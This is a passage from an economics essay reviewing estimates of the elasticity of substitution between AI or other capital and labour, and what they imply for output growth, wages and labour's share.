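Jones and Tonetti take the estimates of σ as an upper limit on λ, citing Gechert and colleagues' 0.3 and Oberfield and Raval's 0.5 to 0.7. This is sound reasoning, but it does not single out 0.3, and their results depend heavily on the choice. If AI made some tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks now account for a fraction s of total cost, output would rise by a factor of

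(1/(1−s))^(λ/(1−λ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP.

| λ | Rise in output if cognitive work became infinitely productive |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

For software alone, which accounts for 2 per cent of GDP, the gain is below 1 per cent when λ is 0.3. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

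The same calculation implies that labour's share would fall only from two thirds to a half. Spending on the infinitely productive tasks falls to zero because they are so cheap, and the other two thirds of cost are split equally between capital and non-cognitive labour. Labour's share would fall somewhat further if the displaced office workers moved into the remaining tasks and lowered pay there.

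Jones and Tonetti cite spending on computers as direct evidence for a low λ. Computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. In the interview, Patel gave the counterexample that renting an H100, an older AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago. Demand from new uses of computing can evidently grow faster than supply, at least for a while.

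#### Cheaper machines and newly automated tasks in the car industry

To separate the effects of better machines from those of newly automated tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. In American car manufacturing, capital's share reached 52 per cent in 2017. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if carmakers had automated no further tasks after 1987, while the machines they already used kept improving, that share would have been at most 16 per cent and the industry would have lost at least 57 per cent of its productivity growth.

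These figures fit the view that improving existing machines raises labour's share and automating new tasks lowers it. The measurement is the weak point, because nobody has checked the AI tool's judgements against factory records. If automation was really half as fast as measured, the estimated gap between how fast machines and workers improve shrinks from 5.5 to 1.4 percentage points a year.

#### Three futures that fit the same past

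Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future under different assumptions about how many tasks will still need people. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so abundant that almost all spending goes to the work they cannot do. If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 36 per cent.

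Calibrated to American business as a whole, the model produces nearly the same growth path in all three cases for about 75 years. Past data, including every estimate of σ, therefore cannot show which case applies. If machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the model's growth paths diverge much sooner, and with full automation income becomes infinite before 2060.

### The same price fall with two elasticities

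Suppose capital's share is 30 per cent and the rental price of machines falls by 90 per cent relative to the wage. In one economy, σ stays at 0.6. In another, σ is 0.6 until the relative price has halved, when machines become able to do most tasks and σ rises to 1.5 for the rest of the fall.

| | σ = 0.6 throughout | σ rises from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per worker | 4 times as many | 17 times as many |
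| Output per worker | +35% | +148% |
| Labour's share (70% at the start) | 85% | 58% |
| Wage, relative to the price of output | +65% | +105% |

An economist who estimated σ during the first part of the price fall would correctly get 0.6 in both economies. But a forecast based on that estimate would put labour's share in the second economy 27 percentage points too high.

Wages rise more in the second economy, although labour's share is lower, because output grows so much. This follows from the CES function with two inputs, in which cheaper capital cannot lower the wage. The function leaves out displacement. Machines that can do most tasks would take over some of them immediately, before their price fell further. If that transfer cut labour's share from 75 to 50 per cent, the remaining price fall would reduce it to 31 per cent. The wage could then rise or fall, depending on how much cheaper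 the machines were than the workers they replaced.

### An elasticity estimated for AI capital

Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI as a separate kind of capital and estimate how well it substitutes for other inputs in the American economy. In their production function, college-educated workers and equipment form a bundle. AI capital combines with that bundle, and the result combines with workers who have no degree. They find these elasticities:

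- 0.89 between AI capital and the bundle of college-educated workers and equipment;
- 0.24 between college-educated workers and equipment;
- about 2.7 between workers without a degree and everything in the larger bundle.

AI capital and the college bundle are thus gross complements, but only just.

The data are annual and cover 1963 to 2024. The estimate rests on the assumption that investors put money into AI capital until its return, after depreciation, equals that of buildings. When the price of AI capital falls, the amount firms install shows how quickly its marginal product declines, which depends on the elasticity. Luduvice and Pinheiro choose the parameters that best fit these returns together with wages, income shares and output.

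They built a price index and a capital stock for AI chips, but these series are too short to estimate the model. Instead, they used all computers and related hardware, and treated them as AI capital from 2013 onwards. Most of that hardware did ordinary office computing for much of the period, so the estimate of 0.89 applies to computers at least as much as to AI.

The conventional 95 per cent interval, 0.88 to 0.91, looks very narrow for about a dozen years of data. Luduvice and Pinheiro also re-estimated the model on 500 artificial samples, built from five-year blocks of the real data, and got a range of 0.76 to 0.95. Two other ways of drawing the samples lowered the bottom of the range to about 0.4. The elasticity was below one in all 1,500 samples, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each search started below one and did not explore values above it. In a separate check on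 the original data, values above one fit substantially worse.

The model also keeps AI's weight in production constant, at about 2.4 per cent of the income of the bundle it belongs to. If AI became more useful over those years, the estimated response to prices would include part of the effect of that improvement. Every estimate from time series has this identification problem.

Whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below one matters less now than it would if AI were a large input. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving the price of AI capital raises output by 1.0 per cent when the elasticity is 0.89 and by 0.4 per cent when it is 1.49.

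#### Models that borrow an elasticity

Some models of AI take the elasticity from the older literature. Jones and Tonetti do so for λ, but caution that σ is only an upper limit. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cite the 0.5 to 0.7 range but do not apply it to AI, because it concerns traditional capital. They know of no direct estimate for Latin America, the region they model, so they compare values of 0.8 and 1.5, based on indirect evidence about which occupations AI could affect.

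In the model, AI is an imported input that only formal firms use, and workers can move to informal jobs. A 1 per cent fall in the price of AI raises formal employment when the elasticity is 0.8 and lowers it when the elasticity is 1.5. The wage rises in both cases, which is consistent with the threshold from Yango's production function, which has the same form. With ordinary capital's share at 40 per cent, cheaper AI lowers the wage only if the elasticity exceeds 2.5. The results show that the direction of the effect on formal employment depends on the elasticity, but they don't provide evidence of its value.

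### Offices and factories

Luduvice and Pinheiro's estimate of 0.89 is most relevant to offices, where many of the college-educated workers in their bundle have jobs. The direct evidence on office work is mixed. In one study they cite, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to others. In another, French firms that adopted AI increased their total employment, including in occupations that researchers had expected AI to displace.

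Neither result gives an elasticity for production workers. The Cleveland model, which assumes that AI does not combine directly with workers without a degree, does not give one either. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite evidence from the American shale boom, when manufacturers replaced less skilled workers with capital, but that capital was not AI.

The closest estimate for AI-driven robots is Cheng and colleagues' 3.8 for Chinese automation machinery, which applies to firms that were already buying such machines. In Hubmer and Restrepo's account, engineering work deters smaller firms from automating. If AI lets robots learn new jobs without that work, those firms could automate too, and the elasticity for the whole sector would rise even if it stayed at 3.8 for firms that already use robots.
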